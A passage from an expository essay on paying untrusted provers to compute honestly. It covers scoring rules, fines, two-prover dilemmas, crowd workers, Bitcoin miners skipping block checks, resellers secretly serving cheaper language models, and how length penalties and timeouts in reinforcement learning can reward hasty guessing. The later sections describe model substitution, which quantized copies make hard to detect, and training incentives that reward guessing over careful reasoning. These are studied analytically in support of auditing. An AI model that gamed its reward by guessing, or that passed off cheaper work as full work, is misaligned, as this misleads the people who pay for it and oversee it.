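Repetition on this scale would also stop the adaptive prover described above. On a tree of a million numbers, a prover that starts computing when 256 inputs remain has practically no chance of getting through all 10,300 passes. To have even a one-in-four chance, it could fail only about one pass in 7,400 on average, which would require doing nearly all the additions. But the verifier would have to do about 206,000 additions, a fifth of the whole task.

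In another appendix, Campanelli and colleagues consider arguments in which a prover earns payment for knowing something, such as the solution to a hard problem or the contents of an archive. They state two conditions for the payments. If a prover can find the solution, searching for it and running the protocol honestly must yield more profit than running the protocol without it. If a prover can't find it, the expected reward must be lower than the cost of taking part. The formal guarantee doesn't cover this second condition or the cost of the search, which depends on the application.

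The second condition would also discourage haste, since a prover that loses money on every careless answer loses more by giving more of them. To meet it, Campanelli and colleagues suggest making participation more expensive by requiring the prover to solve a puzzle for each task, for example by trying strings until one produces a hash with a certain number of leading zeros. They call this a heuristic, and it is still an open problem whether the particular transform they have in mind is secure for rational arguments.

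Under Brier's rule, the puzzle would have to be very large. Honest and careless provers both have to solve it, so it narrows the relative difference in how much they compute. On the string with 60 ones, suppose the puzzle takes w units of work. An honest prover earns 1.52 for 100 + w units, and a prover that announces 50 earns 1.50 for 1 + w. The honest prover earns more per unit only if w is above 7,424, so each honest answer would take more than 75 times as much computation as the count.

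## Can fines or a second prover do the job instead?

Rational proofs allow no negative payments, so a prover paid by Brier's rule earns 1.5 on every task where it announces a probability of one half. A verifier that could fine the prover could take that 1.5 back.

### Subtracting what a guess earns

Suppose the verifier subtracts 1.5 from every payment. Write d for the distance between the announced fraction and one half, so that d = q − ½. The payments then simplify to

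2d − 2d² if the bit is 1, and −2d − 2d² if the bit is 0.

Announcing ½ now earns 0, whichever bit the verifier reads. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which announcement is best, so announcing the true fraction p still maximizes the expected reward, which is then 2(p − ½)².

Now let the bits be fair coin flips. A prover that has read nothing does best to announce half. Each bit it reads moves its best estimate up or down by 1/(2n), with equal chances, because a position it had counted as half a 1 turns out to be a 1 or a 0. Two equally likely moves of that size raise the average of d² by 1/(4n²). A prover that announces its best estimate can expect 2d², so every bit adds 1/(2n²), and a prover that reads k bits earns on average

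k/(2n²).

This is an instance of a general property that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. Under a quadratic rule, new information is worth the squared distance it moves the forecast.

The reward is exactly proportional to the number of bits read, and each bit adds the same amount whatever the earlier bits were, so a prover can't gain by finishing promising strings and abandoning unpromising ones. With enough computation to read n bits, it earns 1/(2n) on average, whether it reads one string to the end or one bit in each of n strings. The inequality in the definition of sequential composability therefore holds with zero tolerance for any number of tasks. Waiting for the verifier's question doesn't help, because the prover has to announce its count before the verifier picks a position.

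Here the prover earns the same reward for the same work whether it answers hastily or carefully, so a verifier could end up with a hundred estimates based on one bit each. Adding a small fixed amount of work per answer makes careful answers more efficient for the prover. If reading a bit and sending an answer each take one unit of work, counting all 100 bits of one string takes 101 units, while reading one bit in each of 100 strings takes 200 for the same reward.

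### Who bears the risk

A full count of 100 random bits earns 0.005 before scaling and costs the prover 100 units, so the verifier must multiply payments and fines by 20,000 for the prover to break even. The largest payment is then 10,000, and the largest fine, for announcing 100 when the bit is 0, is 30,000.

With fines, the verifier pays an average of only 100 per count. Without them, the multiplier of 500,000 that protected a single task made the average payment about 750,000. But fines shift much of the risk to the prover. If the string has 55 ones, an honest prover receives 1,900 or pays 2,100. If the string has exactly 50, the prover gets nothing for its work. A multiplier of 22,000 leaves the prover an average profit of 10 per count. Over 400 counts, its expected profit is 4,000, but the total typically varies by about 44,000 in either direction.

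A verifier can hardly rely on a stranger to pay a fine of 30,000 for a job worth 100, so it needs a deposit for every open task that covers the largest possible fine. For a count of n bits, that fine is 3n times the cost of the count. At a millionth of a dollar per bit, a 100-bit count requires a deposit of three cents. A million-bit count costs one dollar and requires a deposit of three million dollars.

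The deposit has to be the prover's own money. On a single task, the prover's incentives are the same whether the verifier pays it 30,000 in advance or the prover deposits that sum itself. Over many tasks, a guesser would collect 30,000 from the verifier each time, whereas with a deposit it would only get its own money back. Fines also fail if the prover can avoid paying them. A prover that announces 100 without reading anything would earn 0.5 half the time and lose nothing otherwise, which averages 0.25 before scaling. An honest prover that also ignored its fines would earn about 0.04.

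All of this assumes that the prover cares only about its average payment. A risk-averse prover may misreport under a quadratic rule, as Liu and Saona (2026) show in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. In their example, an analyst can earn up to 100 for a forecast and believes a project has a 75 percent chance of success. Reporting 75 percent pays an expected 81.25 but only 43.75 if the project fails, while reporting 50 percent pays 75 for certain, so a sufficiently cautious analyst reports 50 percent.

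With fines, the safe announcement earns 0, so a cautious prover may not bother to count. Raising the multiplier has a limited effect because it raises the risk along with the reward. If a prover has the constant risk aversion that Liu and Saona assume, and would give up 150 units to avoid a coin toss for 2,000, no multiplier makes counting the 100 bits worthwhile. Liu and Saona construct rules that keep such a prover truthful, but the verifier has to know how risk-averse the prover is.

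### When the bits are not coin flips

A guess earns nothing only because the verifier subtracts exactly what an uninformed forecast would earn. If the prover knows that the verifier's strings contain 55 percent ones on average, it can announce 55 without reading and earn 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, as much as it would earn by counting every bit in a string of coin flips. If the average is 60 percent, announcing 60 without reading earns 0.02.

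A verifier that knows the average can correct for it by paying the difference between the prover's score and the score that an announcement of 60 would have received. Announcing 60 without reading any bits then earns 0, and if the bits are independent, each bit read still adds a fixed amount, now 0.48/n². But the verifier must know as much about its inputs in advance as the prover does, which is a strong requirement when a prover serves many customers and sees far more inputs than any one customer does.

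The result also depends on measuring work by the number of bits read, but a processor can count 64 bits in one instruction. Few computations reveal their answer at such an even pace. In the delivery-route search, for example, a prover that stopped early would still earn most of the reward for a small part of the work, with or without fines.

### Scoring rules that pay for research

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a buyer pays for a forecast and the forecaster decides how much research to do. In 1989 Kent Osband considered a forecaster who can make an estimate more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) report in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that a quadratic rule is optimal in that case. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, likewise find that Brier's rule, which is quadratic, is best for a forecaster who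 keeps refining an estimate with more samples. (They find the logarithmic rule best for one who learns a coin's bias by flipping it.) The proportional reward for counting fits this pattern.

Li and colleagues study a forecaster who either does the research or doesn't. If all payments must stay within a fixed range, the strongest incentive comes from a rule they call V-shaped, because the expected reward is lowest for the forecast anyone could make before doing the research and rises in a straight line on both sides. For counting coin flips, the rule amounts to a bet in which the prover says whether 1s or 0s are more common and wins if the verifier's bit agrees. To make a full count worth 100, the bet needs stakes of only 1,256, compared with fines of up to 30,000 under the shifted Brier rule.

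The bet reveals only which bit is more common, however, and it overpays for the first few bits:

| Bits read out of 100 | Brier's rule minus 1.5, times 20,000 | Bet with a fine | Same bet without a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,256 |
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 1,269 |
| 25 | 25 | 51 | 1,307 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,356 |
| Largest fine | 30,000 | 1,256 | 0 |

A prover that reads one bit in each of a hundred strings earns about 1,256 from the bet with a fine, compared with 100 for one full count. Even with a single task, it does best to stop after about 25 bits. So a rule designed for all-or-nothing effort can encourage haste when the prover can divide its effort. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023), which lets the forecaster work gradually, also finds that the rule inducing the most effort need not be V-shaped.

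The last column shows the cheapest payment rule that buys a full count without fines, if the prover can only count everything or nothing. The rule follows from a formula that Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) derive in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* for agents who must never pay the buyer. The prover receives 2,513 if the bit agrees and nothing if it doesn't. Under this rule, a guess earns 93 percent of what a full count earns.

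No other formula does much better if payments can't be negative and depend only on the announcement and one random bit. Let g be the most that a prover can earn on average without reading anything. Take any announcement, and suppose it pays t₁ if the bit is 1 and t₀ if the bit is 0. Made blindly, it earns (t₁ + t₀)/2, so t₁ + t₀ is at most 2g. On a string with 55 ones, an honest prover expects

0.55 · t₁ + 0.45 · t₀ ≤ 0.55 · (t₁ + t₀) ≤ 1.1g.

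A guess therefore earns at least 91 percent of the honest reward for that string under any payment formula. Even if the verifier reads ten different bits instead of one, the honest prover earns at most about 1.7 times as much as a guesser.

### No free lunch

Crowdsourcing platforms, where people label images or transcribe recordings for small sums, don't let customers fine their workers. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, look for the best payment rule under that restriction. The job includes a few questions whose answers the customer already knows, and workers may skip any question. Shah and Zhou want workers to skip exactly the questions on which their confidence is below some threshold. They also require "no free lunch", which means that if a worker attempts some of the known-answer questions and gets all of those wrong, the worker receives the minimum payment, which can be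 zero.

Only one rule meets both demands. With three known questions, a threshold of one half and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents, doubles with each correct answer to a known question and drops to zero after one wrong answer. If the questions are yes/no, a worker who guesses every answer earns 10 cents on average. A rule that added up separate rewards for the three questions would pay that worker 40 cents on average. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) links tasks similarly, with a rule that Li and colleagues describe as requiring a certain number of correct predictions.

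A worker who skips every question still keeps the initial 10 cents, and Shah and Zhou prove that some such payment is unavoidable. If skipping everything paid nothing, a worker who knew nothing would have no reason to skip, since a guess might win something and couldn't lose anything. But the payment can be tiny, about a millionth of the maximum with 20 known questions.

For a machine that either computes an answer or has no information about it, this rule works like recomputing several answers in a batch of yes/no tasks. If the prover computes a share g of the answers and skips the rest, each of s known questions doubles its reward with probability g, so it expects ((1 + g)/2)ˢ of the maximum. The prover would expect the same reward if it guessed the rest by coin flip and the verifier recomputed s answers. With a threshold slightly above one half, skipping becomes better than guessing, so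 the verifier also learns which answers the prover didn't compute. The verifier still has to know some of the answers, and it may have to compute them itself.

### Two provers who check each other

A verifier that can't collect fines or recompute answers can hire a second prover. Adding provers isn't a remedy by itself. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015), for example, still uses Brier's rule, shifted so that nobody pays a fine. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) instead use a three-step mechanism to set the provers against each other, and they take the provers' computing costs into account.

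1. Alice and Bob separately run the same program. Each privately sends the verifier the answer, the number of steps, and the top hash of a hash tree built over the program's memory at every step.
2. If the two reports agree, the verifier pays both provers the cost of the computation plus a small bonus.
3. If they differ, the verifier questions both. A prover that survives the questioning receives somewhat more than twice the largest possible cost of honest work, and one that doesn't receives nothing.

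When the top hashes differ, the verifier follows the disagreement down the two trees. At each level it checks that the hashes fit together and moves to the first branch where Alice and Bob differ. At the bottom it finds the first piece of memory they disagree about and computes the corresponding step itself. For a program with a million steps and a million blocks of memory, this takes about 40 levels. Unlike in the halving protocol, the verifier doesn't rely on chance to find the false step, because it can use the honest prover's report to locate it.

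As long as the provers agree, the verifier only compares two short reports, but each prover must update its hash tree after every step, which takes about 20 hashes if the memory has a million blocks. The verifier also pays for the whole computation twice, although Kong and colleagues say that a verifier with many programs could give most of them to only one prover.

Alice and Bob could skip the work by agreeing to send the same invented report. Suppose an honest run costs 100, answering the verifier's questions costs up to 5, and the bonus is 10. Under Kong and colleagues' formula, each prover receives 110 if their reports match, and the winner of a dispute receives 230.

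| What the provers do | Alice's profit | Bob's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compute | 10 | 10 |
| Both send the same invented report | 110 | 110 |
| Alice computes, Bob sends the invented report | 125 | 0 |

If Alice expects Bob to send the invented report, she earns more by computing the true one, and the same holds for Bob. This is a prisoner's dilemma that works in the verifier's favor. Kong and colleagues prove that both provers report the truth in every equilibrium, so letting them talk beforehand does no harm. But a binding contract that fined a defector more than 15 would keep both provers sending the invented report, and a company that secretly owned both would collect 220 without doing the computation.

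Honesty is also not always the best reply to the other prover. If Bob stops halfway through the program, Alice can win by computing one more step than he did.

The proof assumes that provers buy computation at a fixed price. If their compute budget is limited and there are plenty of tasks, both may again send the same careless answers. Suppose an invented report takes one unit of work, and Alice expects Bob to send the same standard one for every task. Exposing him once would take her 105 units and earn her 230, while spending those units on invented reports would earn her 105 × 110 = 11,550. Neither prover then has a reason to start computing. The verifier could raise the prize for winning a dispute above 11,550, which costs it nothing while the provers agree. But a pair with a binding deal could then stage a dispute and split the prize.

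Kong and colleagues compare their mechanism with several others. Dong and colleagues (2017) use smart contracts to create a similar dilemma, but their verifier must be able to run the whole program itself. TrueBit, a system for the digital currency Ethereum, requires whoever offers a solution to put down a deposit, which they lose if a challenger shows that the solution is wrong. Kong and colleagues note that, in equilibrium, participants still have a small probability of skipping the work and answering at random.

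### Must the verifier be able to reject?

In 2017 Campanelli and Gennaro left open whether every sequentially composable rational proof must be a weak interactive proof, in which the verifier sometimes rejects a false answer and then pays nothing.

The shifted Brier rule meets every part of the definition except the ban on negative payments, and its verifier never rejects anything. Near the true count, its rewards fall as slowly as they did before the shift. This slow decline is therefore harmless as long as an uninformed answer earns nothing, which requires fines when the task is counting coin flips.

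This doesn't answer the question, which is about non-negative rewards. Adding the 1.5 back makes guessing profitable again, and the bound of 91 percent rules out every other formula for a verifier that receives a count and reads one bit. But the bound covers only protocols in which the prover sends just the count. In the addition tree, the prover must also support its total with partial sums, and nobody has shown that a scoring rule applied to such additional messages must fail. The calculation also covers only one function and one distribution of inputs.

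A counterexample would have to leave the honest prover's pay partly to chance, as Brier's rule does, and still pay almost nothing for a guess. If the honest prover instead always receives the highest possible payment, R, and a wrong answer loses at least Δ on average, then a wrong answer must miss the top payment with probability at least Δ/R. A verifier that accepts only when it would pay R therefore has a weak interactive proof, provided Δ/R isn't too small. Shah and Zhou's rule is of this kind, despite its graded payments, and so are contracts that pay only for proven findings. *Brave New Data* (2026) shows that such contracts can be optimal when an expert can certify a discovery. Adding a coin toss before payment wouldn't produce a counterexample, since removing the toss would leave a weak interactive proof.

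## Do people and companies paid per answer behave this way?

The payment rules so far assume a prover that works out what pays best and does it. Crowd workers, cryptocurrency miners and companies that sell access to language models all earn money per piece of output, so their behavior can be used to test the theory. The theory predicts that they will sometimes be careless and that, if tasks are plentiful and effort is scarce, paying them more per answer will not make them more careful.

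### Crowd workers and higher pay

In 2009 Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk. Workers received a fixed payment for each finished task and could go on to another. Workers who were paid more per task finished more tasks but did not do them any better.

This result is weak evidence for the theory, although it looks like an effect of the multiplier M, since a higher rate raises the pay for careful and hasty answers alike. The payment didn't depend on accuracy, so a hasty answer earned as much as a careful one, and multiplying that difference of zero by M still gives zero, whether or not time is short. The workers' time also wasn't fixed, because they evidently worked longer when the rate went up.

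Mason and Watts have another explanation, which they call anchoring. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them. The form of payment mattered more than the amount. A quota, which pays workers only if they finish a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. This result fits the rule of paying for a whole batch or not at all, though anchoring could play a part here too.

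Higher pay improved quality in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, by Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015). A thousand workers each earned 50 cents for proofreading an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had inserted 20 typos. One group got no bonus, another got an extra dollar unconditionally, and a third got the dollar only for finding at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. Both bonuses raised the number of typos found by an average of 1.3. Total pay averaged 97 cents per worker with the conditional bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional one.

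On Mechanical Turk, a customer can reject bad work and pay nothing, so workers have a reason to be careful even if nobody states a standard. This may explain why an unconditional dollar made people more careful. To test this, Ho and colleagues told about half of the workers in each group that finding a single typo would secure their pay. With this guarantee, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos, and workers with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer, which canceled the dollar's effect. Extra money seems to make workers more careful only when they could lose it through careless work.

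The researchers then compared four kinds of task:

| Task | Workers | Did more time go with better work? | Did a $1 bonus for quality help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Reading handwriting | 220 | No | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | No |

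A bonus can't improve answers if more effort doesn't improve them. In the handwriting task, workers without a bonus already got 95 percent of the words right. In the speech task they got only 75 percent, but listening for longer apparently didn't help.

We can use the proofreading figures to estimate roughly what care costs. If a worker finds 0.42 more typos with each extra minute, finding 1.3 more takes about three minutes. This assumes that the extra time causes the improvement, but the study shows only that the two go together. At $6 an hour, Ho and colleagues' target rate, three minutes are worth 30 cents. A $1 bonus easily covers that, while a five-cent bonus, which had little or no effect, covers only half a minute.

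Workers could do each task only once, so reading slowly and carefully meant giving up other work at the platform's ordinary rates, but no further bonuses from the same customer. That customer could offer a bonus large enough to make up for the lost work. If workers could proofread a hundred articles with the same bonus on each, a higher bonus would also increase how much they gave up by reading slowly. The theory is about this case, which neither study tested.

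People also did more than their pay required. Workers who needed to find only five typos for the bonus had little financial reason to keep looking after the fifth. They found fewer typos than workers with a target of 25 percent, but they read just as far into the article.

### Miners who didn't wait to check

Bitcoin keeps its transactions in a public chain of blocks. Miners race to add the next block by solving a hash puzzle, and in 2015 the winner received 25 bitcoins. Before building on someone else's block, a miner is supposed to check that it follows the rules, because the network discards an invalid block and any blocks built on it.

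*Leveraging the Verifier's Dilemma to Double Spend in Bitcoin* (Cao, Decouchant and Yu, 2022) notes that the protocol doesn't directly reward this check. The check also takes time. A block's short header often arrives before the full block, and in Raystonn's mailing-list thread *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations* (2015), the developer Peter Todd estimated that it takes a miner a few seconds to tens of seconds longer to receive and check the whole block. Many miners didn't wait and started work on the next block as soon as they had the header.

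On July 4, 2015, a stricter rule for Bitcoin blocks took effect after miners had signaled support for it in 95 percent of recent blocks. BTC Nuggets, a small miner that hadn't upgraded, produced a block that broke the rule. Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists five more blocks built on top of it, four from F2Pool and one from AntPool, which are pools of miners who share their earnings. The invalid branch lasted 100 minutes. The next day, miners added two blocks to another invalid one. According to the developer Gregory Maxwell, in Raystonn's thread, miners with nearly half of the network's computing power were not checking the blocks they built on.

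None of the invalid blocks earned its 25 bitcoins. CoinDesk (2015) reported that BTC Nuggets and the two pools lost an estimated $50,000 in income.

Skipping the check had probably earned more than that. Blocks arrive every ten minutes on average, so a miner that waits ten seconds to check each one wastes about a sixtieth of its computing power. Half the network earned about 1,800 bitcoins a day, so waiting would have lost it about 30 a day. The five blocks lost on July 4 would have brought in 125 bitcoins, which skipping the check made up for in a little over four days.

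More generally, skipping pays if

seconds saved per block > chance that a block is invalid × seconds wasted on an invalid block.

If skipping the check saves 10 seconds and a mistake wastes 100 minutes, a miner earns more by skipping as long as fewer than one block in 600 is invalid. The reward for a block doesn't affect this threshold. Raising it from 25 bitcoins to 250 would increase both the gain from skipping and the loss from a mistake tenfold, so a miner would have no more reason to check. The theory's claim about M holds almost exactly here.

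Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, worried that invalid blocks may stop being rare if everyone bets on their rarity. Another participant in the discussion, Tier Nolan, replied that miners who skip the check still don't put invalid transactions into their own blocks. Nolan also suggested that a miner go back to the last block it has verified if the full new block hasn't arrived and passed the check within a minute. An invalid block then wastes one minute instead of 100, and skipping the check is profitable unless about one block in six is invalid.

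F2Pool and AntPool apparently had no such safeguard. Nolan pointed out in Raystonn's thread that the violation was visible in the headers alone, so a nearly instant check would have prevented the loss. The incentive explains why the pools didn't wait for full blocks, but poor software contributed at least as much to the length of the false branch.

The two pools also had good reason to trust their source of information. In Wilcox's thread, Todd explained that they connected anonymously to rival pools and looked up which block the rivals were telling their own miners to build on. A rival could fake this only by wasting its own miners' work, so it was a very good guess that the information was real, like the lazy contractor's guess that an electronic coin is valid.

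Miners come closer to the theory's conditions than crowd workers do. Their hardware is fixed in the short run and there is always another block to find, so every second of waiting costs them earnings. The check itself takes little computation, though, so they mostly lack time to wait for data.

Paying miners mainly through transaction fees could change their behavior, though a larger reward can't. A miner that hasn't seen the previous block doesn't know which transactions remain to be processed, so it leaves its own block empty and collects no fees. All five blocks from the two pools were empty. Participants in Wilcox's thread expected skipping validation to become unprofitable once fees make up most of a miner's income. Until then, an attacker can exploit miners who skip it. In simulations by Cao and colleagues where half of the computing power belonged to miners who build on bare headers,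 an attacker with 20 percent of the power slowed the public chain by 69 percent by releasing headers and withholding the blocks.

### Companies that serve a cheaper model

Companies that serve language models usually charge per token, which is a word or part of a word, and the customer sees little besides the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists ways a provider can save computation at the customer's expense. It can run a smaller model than the one it sells, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, and it can do this for only some requests. An overloaded provider might also divert requests to a less busy model without meaning to cheat.

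In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited resellers that offer well-known models cheaply or in countries where the official providers don't sell them. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and they tested eight models from each of three services. Their main test, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the best match was a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

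Errors in the test can hardly explain 11 mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3 percent of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce less than one false alarm on average. The wish to save computation doesn't explain all 11 either, because in four cases the match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

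Gemini 2.5 Flash had the biggest drop in quality, although LLMmap identified it correctly at all three resellers. It answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers don't establish the cause, and they stress that a mismatch doesn't prove intent.

The theory's conditions probably don't hold for these resellers. They sell indirect access to other companies' models, so they can usually buy more computation when they have more customers. Even without a shortage, substituting a cheaper model is profitable if customers can't tell the two models apart, because they pay the same for both. Most of the resellers also have little reputation to lose, since 15 of the 17 are run by individuals whose identity customers can't verify.

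A provider that cheated more carefully would be harder to catch. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the texts of four models from those of their quantized copies, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers worked for some large models, but failed when the quantized copy handled only a fifth of the requests. The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens give a clearer signal, but a provider can withhold them.

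*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals better with partial substitution. The auditor runs the advertised model and measures how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to raise or lower the surprise of all their answers together. The method corrects for this shared shift, then counts the answers that still stand out. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. The next table gives the chance of detecting a substitute for the model Qwen3.8-27B with 200 ordinary requests.

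| Model that answers some of the requests | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

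The earlier version is the hardest to detect, but it is the same size as the advertised model and should take about as much computation, so a provider would save little by using it. The researchers created these mixtures themselves and did not observe any provider using them. They also audited 26 services that they had classified as honest from documentation and a short test, and flagged each one in at most 6.9 percent of simulated audits. Substitution was therefore not common among those services, as far as this method can detect.

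*AgentProv* (2026) argues that tests based on text can falsely accuse honest providers when a model works as an agent, and instead compares which software tools the model uses. This test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions. Cai and colleagues see more promise in processors that can certify which model they ran. This protection reduced tokens per second by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests, but the provider has to agree to use it and the customer has to trust the chip maker.

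### Payments that discourage substitution

A better payment rule would reduce the temptation to cheat. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging per token gives providers an incentive to misreport how the text divides into tokens, and that charging per character removes it. Charging per character doesn't discourage providers from substituting a cheaper model, because that model's characters sell for the same price.

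Like TrueBit, some AI services connected to Ethereum require the provider to put down a deposit. A verifier reruns a random sample of requests and takes part of the deposit if it finds cheating. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) show in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that a deposit large enough to deter one false answer may not deter a long series of them. Suppose a false answer saves the provider 2, the deposit is 1,000, and the verifier reruns 1 percent of requests and takes 20 percent of the remaining deposit each time it catches a false answer. The expected fine for a false answer is then 2, just enough to offset the saving. After the first fine, the deposit is 800 and the expected fine falls to 1.60, which is less than the saving.

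Shang and colleagues estimate that this lets a persistent cheat earn 1.5 to 8 percent more than an honest provider in three existing systems. Taking the whole deposit after the first offense would remove that advantage. They instead propose basing checks and fines on the provider's record and releasing the deposit gradually. In simulations, these changes reduced the profit from cheating by 31 to 54 percent.

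The shrinking deposit would be a problem even with unlimited computation. If computation is scarce, the initial fine also has to be larger. Suppose an honest answer sells for $1.50 and costs $1.00 to compute, and a substitute model needs a tenth of the computation. A provider with idle machines saves 90 cents by cheating, so an expected fine of 90 cents is enough. A provider with full machines and customers waiting can sell ten substitute answers for $15 in the time one honest answer takes. For cheating to be no more profitable than honesty, the expected fine has to be $1.35 per false answer, which leaves the provider 15 cents for each. A tenth of the work then earns a tenth of the reward, which is again the condition for sequential composability.

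An outside auditor can't tell how busy a provider's machines are, and so can't tell which of the two fines would be enough. Shang and colleagues value the saving at the difference between the two models' market prices. If prices are proportional to computation, that difference is also $1.35, and a deposit based on it is large enough even for a busy provider.

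## When does a model pay for its own computation?

A company that secretly serves a cheaper model saves money on every answer. Training can also make a model answer hastily, even though the model itself saves no money, if hasty answers receive higher scores. Whether they do depends on how, if at all, developers penalize computation during training.

In reinforcement learning on graded answers, a model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader, often a program that has the solution, scores each one. In the common version described in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the training program compares each score with the average for that question, then adjusts the model to make answers like the above-average ones more likely and answers like the below-average ones less likely. This works even if the model doesn't want a high score. *AI Alignment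 via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls a behavior incentivized only when the training signal locally raises its probability, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

The model corresponds to the prover, the grader to the verifier, and the score to the reward. The tokens the model writes correspond to the prover's cost, and most of them are in a chain of reasoning before the answer.

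The parallel breaks down because ordinary training makes those tokens free. The score depends only on the answer, and the training program decides how many questions the model gets, so a model that finishes early gets no extra ones. Haste therefore gains nothing by itself. Training even favors the opposite, since Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, prove that no finite expected stopping time is optimal when the reward ignores length. (This can hold only if further reasoning keeps raising the chance of a right answer, however slightly.)

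Suppose a model is right with probability 1 − e^(−t/1000) after t tokens of reasoning. Its accuracy is then 63 percent after 1,000 tokens, 95 percent after 3,000 and 99 percent after 4,605. If it has only one question to answer and is not charged for tokens, each additional token slightly raises its expected score, so it should reason until it is nearly certain.

### A price on every token

The simplest way to charge a model for computation is a length penalty, a deduction from its training reward for each token it writes. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard form for an answer of ℓ tokens:

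reward = 1 − γℓ if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

The factor γ is small enough that a right answer still earns more than a wrong one. Under this formula, longer answers earn less only if they are right.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a deduction that applies to right and wrong answers alike:

deduction = the smaller of C and k · ℓ/L, with k = k₀ · e^(−(b − b₀)/τ).

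L is a reference length. C is the largest possible deduction, so once the deduction reaches C, further tokens don't increase it. The prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and b₀ is the lowest level that DeepSeek uses in training. The deduction per token is smaller at higher effort levels, and τ determines how quickly it falls as b rises. The training program compares an answer only with others at the same effort level, so the model learns a suitable length for each level.

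Below that limit, the model should stop when another token costs more than it adds to the chance of a right answer. With the curve above and a price of λ per token, this happens when

e^(−t/1000)/1000 = λ,

and the model's accuracy at that point is 1 − 1000λ. A deduction of 0.01 per thousand tokens leaves it at 99 percent, a deduction of 0.1 lowers it to 90 percent, and a deduction of 0.5 lowers it to 50 percent. DeepSeek's own justification for the exponential formula assumes a curve of the same kind, on which the benefit of additional tokens decays exponentially.

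A length penalty deducts a fixed amount from the model's score for each unit of computation, so a larger reward for correct answers reduces errors again, as it did for a prover with a single task. If developers double the score for a correct answer and leave the deduction unchanged, the model's error rate halves.

A uniform deduction per token ignores how much reasoning a question needs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to estimate difficulty from the share of sampled answers that are right and deduct more per token on easy questions. But a short chain of reasoning incurs the same small deduction whether the question was easy or the model guessed. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that generates search queries, points out that a short chain can mean either that the request was obvious or that the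 model guessed a popular query without using the input.

### Caps and timeouts

Developers can also cut the model off at a maximum length. In *DLER* (2025), NVIDIA used such a cap as its only length penalty and shortened answers by more than 70 percent, with better accuracy than earlier shortening methods. Tokens below the cap carry no penalty, so the model has a reason to be brief only when it might reach the cap before finishing.

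How strongly a length limit discourages computation depends on the score for an unfinished answer. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) gives an unfinished answer 0 and also deducts up to half a point in proportion to length. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to an answer that exceeds the limit and 0 to a wrong one.

Suppose a model can guess now and be right a quarter of the time. If it continues, it will finish with the right answer with probability f and otherwise hit the token cap. Ignoring any further deduction for length, continuing is better than guessing when f is above 0.25 if an unfinished answer scores 0. If an unfinished answer scores −1, continuing earns f − (1 − f) on average, which exceeds 0.25 only when f is above 0.625. The harsher rule therefore makes guessing attractive on the questions that need the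 most reasoning. A timeout works the same way with seconds instead of tokens, except that an agent may also lose time waiting for the programs it runs.

### Answers that arrive too late for training

Even without a cap or a penalty, the training system may treat slow answers differently. A few answers usually take far longer than the rest, and according to *Seer* (2025), waiting for them can take nearly half of the time spent generating answers. Many systems avoid the wait by training on whatever has finished. Short answers then dominate the first batches, as both *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warn. Solar's developers worried that training would pick up a false link between length and reward.

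Whether the model learns to answer quickly depends on how the system treats answers that arrive too late. Suppose half of a model's answers are quick and right 50 percent of the time. The other half are slow and right 80 percent of the time, but half of these slow answers arrive too late.

- If the system leaves the late answers out, the remaining ones average 0.6. Slow answers still score 0.8, so training makes them more likely, though it has fewer of them to learn from.
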